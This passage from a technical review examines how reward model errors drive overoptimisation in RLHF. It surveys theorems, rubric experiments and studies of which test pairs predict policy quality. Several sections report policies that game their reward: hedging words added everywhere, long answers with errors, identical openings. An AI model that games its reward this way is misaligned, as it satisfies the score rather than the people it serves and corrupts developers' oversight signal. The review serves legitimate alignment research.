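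They prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the original policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, by very rarely producing responses with enormous scores. To raise the average by about 10, a policy could score above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, or above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of them. If the original chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats for the first option and 0.0003 nats for the second. If the chance is e^(−t), a light tail, the KL divergence is about 10 nats for both.

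When the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such a policy is no better than the original policy's, however high its score. The theorem shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve quality.

They prove a similar result for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, the average quality of the remaining responses falls back to the original average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, average quality rises without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper bound.

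Light tails are not enough without independence, as one of their examples shows. True quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model scores the best and worst responses exactly right, but adds a random error with a variance of 4 to any response whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Keeping the responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74, but raising the threshold to 4 lowers it to about 0.32. Among the responses that score above 4, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. (The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises further. It should tend to 1, because the highest scores come increasingly from the top of the mediocre range, but it still never approaches the quality of the excellent responses.)

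Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for text sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Doing so would raise the policy's average score by less than 0.03.

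These results are only somewhat reassuring about heavy tails. The models are small and dated, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors. The theory predicts that light-tailed, independent errors won't cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors weren't independent of quality, as in their example of the mediocre responses.

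### Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Bai and colleagues looked for overrated responses in the output of trained policies. They randomly split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to score highly on the first reward model and checked the responses with the second. Both halves contained the same kinds of pairs, so the two reward models should have had similar accuracy on a static test.

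Early in training, the two reward models gave the policy similar scores. In the experiments with 52-billion-parameter reward models, they began to disagree after about 150,000 training samples, with the first model giving higher scores. The policy was increasingly producing responses that the first model overrated and the second did not. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust.

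Optimising any noisy score raises it faster than an independent score, so the disagreement doesn't prove that quality fell. The test also can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as overrating confident answers with subtle mistakes.

The reward model also substantially overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later versions of a policy when they compared versions of a later policy from different stages of training. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model's predictions used existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held new ones with the policies. Bai and colleagues say other likely causes include responses the reward model overrated and score differences that may not add up correctly across several versions.

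In another experiment, a trained policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the comparison data. A static test contains few responses with such high scores, so it provides little evidence about the reward model's errors on them.

Meta kept collecting comparisons from its latest Llama 2 models because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses unlike those in its training data. Meta's claim about distinct responses is therefore most convincing for pairs written by the current policy. Even if a reward model ranks 95% of clear pairs correctly in a static test, the optimised policy may have learned to produce the kind of response found in the other 5%, or a kind that the test never included.

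## Accuracy among the best responses

An optimised policy mostly writes responses that the reward model scores highly, so errors on those responses should matter more than errors elsewhere. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) argues more specifically that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the best responses, and that a reward model most needs to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The paper's mathematics supports the first claim better than the second.

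### From gold score to proxy score

The argument uses a function f that converts a response's gold score into its proxy score, the number the reward model gives it. A perfect reward model has f(r) = r. If f(0.95) = 0.05, the reward model badly underrates a response that is nearly the best.

The theorem assumes that the gold scores of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a gold score is a percentile, and a response that scores 0.9 is better than 90% of what the original policy writes. It also assumes that the function f only rearranges these scores, so the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 too. Under these assumptions, the reward model can put responses in the wrong order, but it can't bunch their scores together or give one response an enormous score.

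With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(u/β), where u is the proxy score. Because proxy scores are evenly spread, the new policy's responses have the density

w(u) = e^(u/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

at proxy score u. The denominator makes the total equal one. A response with proxy score u has gold score f⁻¹(u), so averaging over all the policy's responses gives

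win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The win rate is the chance that a response from the new policy beats one from the original policy. It equals the average gold score because gold scores are percentiles.

The KL divergence doesn't depend on f, because it depends only on the proxy scores, which are evenly spread whatever f is. For small β the divergence is about log(1/β) − 1, or 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01. Each kind of error therefore leaves the policy equally far from its starting point, so the theorem allows a fair comparison between them.

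### The cost of different errors

The figures below are this report's own calculations from this formula, not results from the paper. The second column gives the reward model's pairwise accuracy on random pairs from the original policy.

| Error in the reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 99% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
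| Best tenth in random order | 99.5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 99% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Best 1% and worst 1% exchanged | 96% | 80.6% | 36.4% |
| All but the best tenth in reverse order | 19% | 64.2% | 99.0% |

Reversing the worst tenth of responses causes a loss of about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point at β = 0.1, because the policy almost never produces them. Reversing the best tenth lowers pairwise accuracy just as much as reversing the worst tenth, but causes a loss of one percentage point at β = 0.1 and eight at β = 0.01. So far, these results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues.

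Swapping the best and worst 1% does far more damage. At β = 0.01, it leaves the policy worse than the original, with a win rate below 50%. Nearly all of the harm comes from moving the worst responses to the top. At β = 0.1, the win rate would be 89.0% if the reward model only moved the best 1% to the bottom and shifted everything else up slightly, but 81.5% if it only moved the worst 1% to the top.

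This happens because the formula weights each response by an exponential of its proxy score, so an error matters if it affects responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, the ones it ranks highest are still better than 90% of the original policy's output, but if it ranks a terrible response highest, the policy learns to write terrible responses.

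Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows that this depends on the amount of optimisation. A reward model that ranks only the best tenth correctly and reverses the rest is almost perfect at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 it loses 26 points, because 37% of the policy's responses still come from outside the top tenth. If it ranks the best 40% correctly, it loses less than one point at β = 0.1, which fits the paper's finding that 40% is near-optimal. In each of these cases the reward model also keeps every weaker response out of the top group. This accounts for most of the benefit, since putting the best tenth in random order loses only half a point at β = 0.1.

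Win rates understate the value of ordering the best responses correctly. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and β = 0.01. A perfect reward model then produces a policy whose responses average about 2.5 standard deviations above the original mean. If the reward model puts the best tenth of responses in random order, the policy's responses average only about 1.8 standard deviations above that mean. The win rate falls by just four points, from 99% to 95%, but the policy loses more than a quarter of the improvement in quality. A developer who has already eliminated bad responses could reasonably care about this loss.

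If a few responses score far above the rest, a real policy will concentrate on them more than the theorem's assumptions allow. The function f also gives the same proxy score to any two responses of equal quality, which rules out a reward model that favours the longer of two equally good answers. This second restriction is easy to remove by replacing f⁻¹(u) with the average gold score of all responses whose proxy score is u.

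### Rubrics that separate strong responses

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use rubrics instead of conventional reward models. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini then checks each response against the list, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

A rubric written from the prompt alone may not separate two strong responses. In one example, a user describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the likely cause, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the responses and revised the rubric. Among other changes, it added a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

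The researchers compared rubrics that were refined with different responses. Some were refined with one pair of "good" responses from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and others with one pair of "great" responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two more versions went through four rounds of refinement, each using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. One of these versions took its responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and the other took them from 16 leading models to make them more diverse.

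They used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model with little post-training, by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

The accuracy test used 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses from Qwen3-8B (the "high-reward region") and one pair from Qwen3-8B-Base (the "low-reward region"). GPT-4.1's preference counted as correct. Each rubric's verdict was the majority of five gradings, and a tie counted as an error.

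| Rubric | Accuracy, high region | Accuracy, low region | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Win rate, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 39.7% |

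With four great pairs, accuracy rose by 8.9 points in the high region and 2.7 in the low region, and the policies improved in every domain. Refining the rubrics with great pairs also delayed overoptimisation. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs kept their gains until late in the run.

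The best evidence for the theory comes from replacing one good pair with one great pair. This raised accuracy in the high region by 3.6 points and lowered it in the low region by 1.2, and the policies still improved in all three domains. If only overall accuracy mattered, they should have improved less.

### Limits of the accuracy comparison

Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. If a third of the high-region pairs were tied under the initial rubric, an accuracy of 40.3% would mean that the rubric was right on about 60% of the untied pairs. Accuracy could then rise to 49% with that share unchanged if ties fell to about 19% of pairs. Breaking ties is useful if the new verdicts are right more often than not, but it is different from correcting wrong rankings.

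The pairs in the two regions also come from different models, and two responses from Qwen3-8B are probably closer in quality than two from its less reliable base version. The lower accuracy in the high region could therefore reflect smaller quality gaps within pairs rather than higher overall quality. Comparing different rubrics on the same pairs avoids this problem.

Qwen3-8B's responses also stand in for those that a trained policy would produce. The trained policies won at most half of their comparisons against Qwen3-8B, so its responses may be better than theirs and contain different mistakes. If a policy learned to exploit a flaw in the rubric during training, pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B might never include an example.

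The diverse rubrics trained the best policy in every domain, including a win rate of 34.4% against 31.4% in health, but were slightly less accurate in the high region than the rubrics from four great pairs. The 1.3-point difference in accuracy may be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sorting the five sets of rubrics by accuracy in either the high or the low region gives the same order as their policies' health win rates, except for one swap between neighbours. Five sets are too few to show which region matters more.

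GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the correct answers and judged the policies, while a smaller model from the same family did the grading. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup, following the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, so that disagreement between judges wouldn't confuse the comparison. But any bias GPT-4.1 has would be mistaken for quality. They partly address this with HealthBench, which grades medical answers against rubrics written by experts. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.335 with four great pairs and 0.351 with diverse ones.

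The results don't transfer easily to conventional reward models. In an appendix experiment, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 and used them for reinforcement learning on the health prompts. Pairs from the base policy led to a win rate of 26.8%, about the same as a rubric refined with one great pair. Pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to only 22.4%. Using both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at about 0.303. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward model had learned superficial features the judge favours.

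Training on excellent responses therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the best responses the policy can write. However, these reward models had only 5,000 pairs of each kind and went through them ten times, which makes memorisation likely. Zhang and colleagues note that others have used far more data to train successful reward models on responses from outside models.

### What optimisation selects in practice

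None of the later studies repeats this comparison of regions, but several examine the responses that optimisation actually favours. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, do so for best-of-n selection. They write its expected quality as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the reward model's scores. This has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' theorem, with n·u^(n−1) in place of the exponential. It also allows responses with the same score to differ in quality. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Selection can get worse as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

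To find out how often this happens, they analysed public data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers. Each prompt had 32 responses. They compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the share among the top four was at least as high. All six exceptions were on programming problems. With one 7-billion-parameter reward model, the share of correct programs fell by 17 points between n = 1 and n = 32.

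A reward model's top scores can be actively misleading, but this was rare in this data. Ranking accuracy on ordinary pairs identified these failures, where limiting n would help, almost as well as the quality of the top responses did. On a statistic for which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, ranking accuracy scored 0.972 and top-response quality scored 0.983, a difference that could easily be chance.

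This challenges the view that standard accuracy misses the errors that matter, but only to a limited extent. The test separates correct answers from wrong ones rather than excellent answers from great ones, and reinforcement learning can optimize much harder against a reward model than choosing among 32 responses does. A flaw found only in the top 0.1% of scores would hardly affect best-of-32. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-n got worse with a reward model that ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

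Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence of inaccuracy among the best responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), which shares some authors with *Chasing the Tail*, trained policies on medical and science questions. One model graded responses against a rubric during training, and a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. This avoids relying on a single judge and measures errors on the policy's own responses as they change.

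Their weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria when it graded the original policy. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. The three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

Some increase is natural, because a policy that has stopped improving gains few genuine credits, so mistakes make up more of the total. But with a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria at the start, mistakes stayed between 15% and 28% of the total, with no upward trend. After step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

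Some problems remained even with stronger grading. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges who compared responses without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric that rewards answers for including useful content can give a high score to a long answer with errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar decline with fixed rubrics. On one set of research questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak as training continued.

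The choice of judge can hide such changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), 94% of one policy's responses began with the same line at the point where the gold model rated that policy highest.

### When the best responses are equally good

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that every percentile is better than the one below, with no ties in quality. But on many prompts the best responses are equally good, and a reward model that ranks them is using something other than quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that this does real harm.

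One example is a user who asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. One popular reward model scores Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It scores Jack Sock, who didn't win that year, −18.8. Its bias toward famous names is large enough to rank Sock, a wrong answer, above Farah, a correct one.

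The paper replaces accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of responses with different quality in which the better response scores clearly higher. Specificity is the share of pairs of equally good responses whose scores differ by no more than 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, four reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of 35% to 45%.

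One experiment shows how a policy can exploit these arbitrary differences. The reward models were trained mostly on pairs in which only one response followed the user's instructions. In the rest, both responses were equally correct and the label favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When these hedging pairs made up a fifth of the data, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. It eventually answered a riddle with "possibly" in almost every sentence.

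Their remedy is to merge scores that are too close to distinguish. To estimate the reward model's uncertainty roughly, they score each response several times while randomly switching off parts of the model. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount then get the same reward. Across 24 comparisons with four real reward models, merging scores improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no significant difference in 14. The 14 include a fall from 51.6% to 33.4% on a maths benchmark, where one of three training runs collapsed, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the method is always safe.

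Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, take almost the opposite approach. They observe that late in training a policy's responses become more alike and reward models often give them nearly identical scores. They see this as a loss of useful signal and add a training term that spreads the scores apart. They also keep updating the reward model on pairs of the responses it scores highest and lowest. If it overrates the top response, this update can reinforce the mistake. Their complete method improved policies, but it also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so the improvement may not come from spreading the scores.

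Finer distinctions among the best responses help when they reflect a real advantage, such as a call for urgent imaging in a medical answer, rather than an arbitrary preference, such as one Wimbledon winner over another. A rubric that rewards the call for imaging should train a better policy. Zhang and colleagues' method partly guards against arbitrary preferences because each new criterion is written in words and has to describe a good answer. A conventional reward model trained on the same pairs has no such restriction, which may be why it learned less from excellent responses.

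### Level and gap together

The argument for the best responses is about how good the responses in a pair are, while Meta's argument for clear pairs is about the quality gap between them. The theorem can account for both. Suppose a small group of responses at one percentile trades proxy scores with a group of the same size at another. The win rate then falls by the size of the group times the quality gap times the difference in w(u), the weight that the policy gives to each score. The table applies this formula at β = 0.1 to groups of 0.1% of responses. These are also original calculations.

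| Percentiles that trade scores | Quality gap | Win rate lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50th and 40th | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 50th and lowest | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Highest and 90th | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Highest and lowest | 1 | 1.0 |

Within either half of the table, an error on the pair with the wider gap does more harm, as Meta's claim implies. But an error on the close pair at the top does nearly 20 times as much harm as one on the clear pair in the lower half, as Zhang and colleagues' claim implies. The two views are compatible, and the worst error is giving the bad response in a clear pair one of the highest scores.

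The theorem describes the ideal end of training, and real training may stop well before that point. Shang and colleagues analyse what happens along the way in a simplified setting. They agree that errors are mostly harmless when a response's proxy score is below the policy's average, since training makes such responses rarer. But they also prove that errors on very unlikely responses have little effect when training is limited. In the simplest version of their model, the push on a response is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average.

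Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a decent one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The push towards the decent response is about 90 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy can then favour the decent response for a long time, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. Scoring the decent response too low would speed up progress towards the best one. Ranking the best responses perfectly is therefore less valuable when the policy rarely writes them.

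This makes it hard to choose which pairs to label. A close pair of strong responses could be more valuable than a clear pair of weak ones, but its label is more likely to be wrong. Neither pair is likely to contain the most damaging case, a bad response that the reward model scores near the top. Two responses from a leading model may both be too good to be such a case, and random responses from the original policy rarely include an uncommon flaw.

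## Which test pairs predict the optimised policy

A developer choosing between real reward models can see only the errors they make on a test set, and needs to know whether the model that does best on it will also produce the best policy. Several teams have investigated this by taking reward models of known accuracy, optimising a policy against each one and comparing the results.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold model

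In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Any of the ten could serve as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised a policy against each reward model using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. They measured quality as the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model. A result of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative result means the policy got worse.

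Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy often produced quite different ones. Swapping which of two reward models counts as gold shows this most directly. Accuracy stays the same because the two models agree on the same pairs either way, but the policy results differed.

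Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved this numerically, but it has a simple solution. At an accuracy of a, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

sin²(π(a − ½)).

This is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Some of the measured results were far from this curve. As selection became stronger, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though the accuracies were similar. Independent normal noise can't cause a fall, so those proxies' errors were probably related to the content of the responses.

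The correlations are imprecise for a sample of 90 combinations, because those combinations come from only ten reward models. The PPO correlation also varies between experiments. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues tested several KL penalties with the same reward models, and the correlation without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. That is plausible, but the increase is not much larger than the difference between the two results without a penalty.

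### How good, and how different, the two responses should be

To find out which test pairs are most informative, Wen and colleagues had the gold model rank many responses to each prompt and sorted the responses into bins by rank. They built separate test sets, each taking the preferred response from one bin and the rejected response from another. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the optimised policy best when the preferred response came from the middle bins and the rejected one from lower bins. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred response came from the higher bins and the rejected one from the middle bins.

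Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO optimising harder, which makes accuracy on high-quality responses more important. This agrees with the theory that the best responses matter more as optimisation gets stronger. But it doesn't fully explain the best-of-n result, since best-of-1,280 usually selects a response whose reward model score is in the top fraction of a percent. Neither result supports using pairs of excellent and merely great responses, which the rubric experiments emphasised. The pairs that best predicted PPO's results combined a high level of quality with a substantial gap between the two responses.

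A pair can also be a poor predictor even if misranking it would be very harmful. If all ten reward models rank the best responses above the worst, those pairs can't distinguish between the models. Near-ties don't distinguish between them well either, so pairs with a moderate gap may be the most informative.

The experiment may also understate how much the choice of pairs matters. The reward models differed only in how many of their training labels were flipped, and a model trained on more flipped labels is probably worse on every kind of pair. Reward models with different weaknesses might be equally accurate on one band but differ widely in accuracy on another.

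Using more responses per prompt made accuracy slightly more predictive. With five responses, accuracy over all ten possible pairs correlated at 0.66 with best-of-n results and 0.67 with PPO results, compared with 0.64 for both with two responses. Expected calibration error hardly predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is weak evidence against calibration in general, because best-of-n ignores the size of score differences and the gold model's labels included no measure of uncertainty.

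Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined the similarity of the two responses instead. (This is not the team that tested soft labels.) They judged benchmark designs by how well the scores tracked overoptimisation, and recommended minimising every difference between the preferred and rejected responses except correctness. If the correct solution to a maths problem is also longer and better formatted, a reward model can choose it without checking the maths. The advice is therefore to use pairs with similar text, such as the two proofs that differ by one wrong sign, not pairs with a small quality gap.

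Kim and colleagues also recommend several comparisons per prompt and responses from a variety of language models. Their earlier maths benchmark, described in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared each preferred solution with several rejected ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. But the benchmark designs that correlated most closely with overoptimisation were worse at predicting some other measures of policy performance, so they advise against making that correlation the goal of a benchmark.

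### Predicting how people will vote

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people instead of a gold model to judge the policies. To test their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the responses with nine reward models. For each prompt and reward model, they made a training pair from the response the model scored highest, as the preferred response, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, as the rejected response. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs using DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena to compare the policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

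Pairwise accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, was the best predictor of the policies' ratings. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall. The correlation for pairwise accuracy reached 0.80 when they used each reward model's scores on its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

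Two rank correlations, Spearman and Kendall, were close to zero. They measure how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 language models matches voters' ranking. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in such a ranking, but DPO depended on choosing between responses from one language model to one prompt. This result doesn't conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rank correlations predicted policies about as well as accuracy did, because those correlations were calculated between responses to the same prompt.

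Nine policies are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it isn't adjusted for the number of metrics Frick and colleagues compared. The policies' ratings were also close together, from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine were slightly below the original model's 1178.

The use of DPO also limits how far the result generalises. The reward models scored only responses that the original policy had already written, so the policies could not search for new responses that a reward model overrated. Only the order of the scores affected the training pairs, so two reward models that ranked the responses identically would have produced the same policy, regardless of the size of their score differences. Accuracy on ordinary votes appears to be a good guide for choosing DPO training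 pairs, but Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Identical rankings, different spreads

In reinforcement learning, a reward model can rank every response correctly and still improve the policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared score difference between two randomly drawn responses.

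In Shang and colleagues' simplified setting, the push on a response shrinks as its score approaches the policy's average, so every push is close to zero when all the likely responses have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in true quality as well as in the reward model's own score.

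In an invented example, a policy writes responses A, B, C and D equally often and almost never writes E. Two reward models rank all five correctly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (best) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Score of B | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Score of C | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| Score of D | −0.8 | 0.94 |
| Score of E (worst, almost never written) | −1.0 | −1.00 |
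| Reward variance | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| Initial push towards A | 0.225 | 0.0075 |

Both reward models have 100% accuracy in every band, and best-of-n would select the same responses with either. But the push towards A is 30 times as strong with the first model, which has the wider spread. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the ideal policy for the first model writes A about 37 times as often as D, compared with only 1.13 times for the second.

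Dividing each model's scores by their spread among the policy's own responses would make the two models equivalent here. Some training algorithms do this, including the standard form of GRPO, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Stretching the scores to a common range wouldn't help, because both models already use the same range.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, all labelled by a gold model. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table shows the gold model and four of the six reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

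| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. The compressed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold model. This advantage was temporary because gains from imperfect reward models tended to level off sooner, and further training on them could eventually make the policy worse.

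After one pass, the increase in gold score had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses ranked the other five in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

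Accuracy on UltraFeedback was more misleading, because the reward models that did well there but poorly on the policy's own responses led to worse policies and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the policy being optimised. The source of the test responses was more likely to matter for Razin and colleagues, whose reward models learned from different responses, than for Wen and colleagues, whose reward models all learned from the same ones.

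High variance in a reward model's scores helps only if it reflects quality. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold score didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of them is right for every policy.

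### When moderate accuracy does best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. They varied accuracy by stopping reward model training at different points, which gave ranges of 49–69% for the relevance models, 64–77% for the factuality models and 44–70% for the completeness models. They show the results in surface plots and give no correlation coefficient.

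The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracy was only 70–78%, hardly better than the best models under test. A policy that looked worse may therefore have been better in ways their scores didn't capture. Each comparison also has only one most accurate reward model, so if ten were equally useful and the results were noisy, a less accurate one would come first nine times out of ten.

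Reward variance might explain some of the results, but the pattern is inconsistent. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best T5-small policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model, but for factuality its scores were less variable.

### Low correlations in later work

Shang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with 13 reward models, four language models and RLOO. They measured each policy's improvement with a gold model. No version of accuracy they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with this improvement, and some correlations were negative.

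One version, harm-aware accuracy, ignores a misranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average score. Suppose the average is 2, the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1. Standard accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will usually make both responses rarer. If the responses score 2.5 and 3 instead, both measures count an error. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies better than standard accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help.

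This stratifies by level, but it uses the reward model's scores instead of true quality and doesn't separate near-ties from clear pairs.

A narrow range of accuracies can also weaken the correlation. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 were between 73% and 76%. These accuracies had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also included the quality of the reward models' written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Some of the correct verdicts evidently rested on bad reasoning, which accuracy doesn't measure in any band.

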